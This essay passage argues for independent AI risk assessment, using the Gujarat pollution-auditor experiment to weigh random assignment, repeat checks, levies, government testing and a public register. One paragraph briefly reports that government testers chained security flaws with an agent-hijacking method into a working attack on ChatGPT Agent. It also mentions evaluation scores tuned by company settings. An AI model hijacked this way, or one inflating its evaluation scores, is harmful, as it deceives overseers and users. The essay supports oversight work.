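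The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones. The new rules made four changes.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, enough to cover the cost of proper measurement and a modest profit.
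- Independent technical staff went back to measure a random sample of about a fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles of dust and soot. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had concealed or missed nearly nine in ten of the violations. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the independent measurements showed only 19% in that range.

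Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cuts came from the heaviest polluters, which also faced the greatest risk of action from the regulator once it had accurate figures. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

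Because the four changes came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements were probably a strong deterrent. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a one-in-five chance of a second measurement, the chance that at least one gets checked is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

### What carries over to AI

Competent people can give false reassurance when the firm they assess controls their next job. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors and can decline to invite one back. METR takes no fee, but its wish to preserve relationships still affected what it contested and published in its pilot. Unpaid assessors still need access, so for checks to be independent, someone other than the company would have to control both payment and access.

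Repeat checks would also work in AI risk assessments. If METR classifies 1,000 of a model's conversations, a second organisation could classify a random 200 of them without seeing METR's answers. This would detect carelessness as well as favouritism, and the company would have to share only those 200 conversations with the second organisation.

Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations can assess advanced models, whereas Gujarat had enough accredited auditors to spread across hundreds of plants. A test of biological risk needs a specialist such as SecureBio, so there may be only one or two candidates. The choice would shrink further if companies barred assessors from working for two rivals at once. An independent body could instead choose from a short list and let the company object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

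A pollution reading is also easier to verify than a judgment about a model. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and the law sets the limit, whereas competent AI assessors can disagree about which test harness to use or whether a refusal counts as a failure. The Gujarat auditors were mostly reporting false numbers, which a second measurement exposes. But repeating an AI test with the company's settings will reproduce a tuned score, so the second assessor must be free to change them.

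The plants also had to submit to audits, and the regulator could punish them for what the audits revealed. Accurate reports alone might not have led them to cut pollution. An AI company that invites assessors mainly risks embarrassment, although that could be costly if it has shareholders.

### Who could pay instead

METR relies on donations. METR's *Featured Research* says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

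METR accepts substantial free use of the companies' models, for its own research as well as its assessments. This isn't cash, but long tests are expensive, and an assessor that suddenly had to pay full price might run fewer of them. An assessor that depends on donations could also have a reason to find danger, because many people who fund this work already worry about AI risk. Donors can also lose interest, which would be a problem for checks that have to continue for years.

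A levy would make the industry pay without letting a company choose its assessor. If the largest developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million a year, almost three times METR's recent commitments. The charge has to be compulsory and independent of the findings, and someone other than the companies has to spend the money. A levy can still go wrong if companies can choose who receives their fees. US banks pay fees to their federal supervisor, and before the 2008 financial crisis some could change supervisor by changing their type of licence. A supervisor that lost a large bank also lost that bank's fees. AI companies shouldn't be able to switch assessors in the same way.

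Governments can also run the tests themselves at taxpayers' expense. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart. CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. Testers with less time might have stopped at the first conclusion. Government testers can draw on national security expertise and don't depend on fees from the company, but under a voluntary agreement they still need its cooperation. A government that wants its own companies to beat their competitors may also prefer to warn them privately rather than publish a critical report.

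A public register could be a cheap way to reveal assessments that end without a published report. Medical researchers have to register many clinical trials before starting them, so that trials with disappointing results can't disappear. An AI register would list each assessment when it starts, with its scope, access, funding and redaction rules, and later add the report or the reason there isn't one. California's new register lists auditors but not the assessments they begin. METR already labels the assessments on its website as partnerships or as work with no company involvement, but only an outside register with compulsory entries would include those that companies had stopped.
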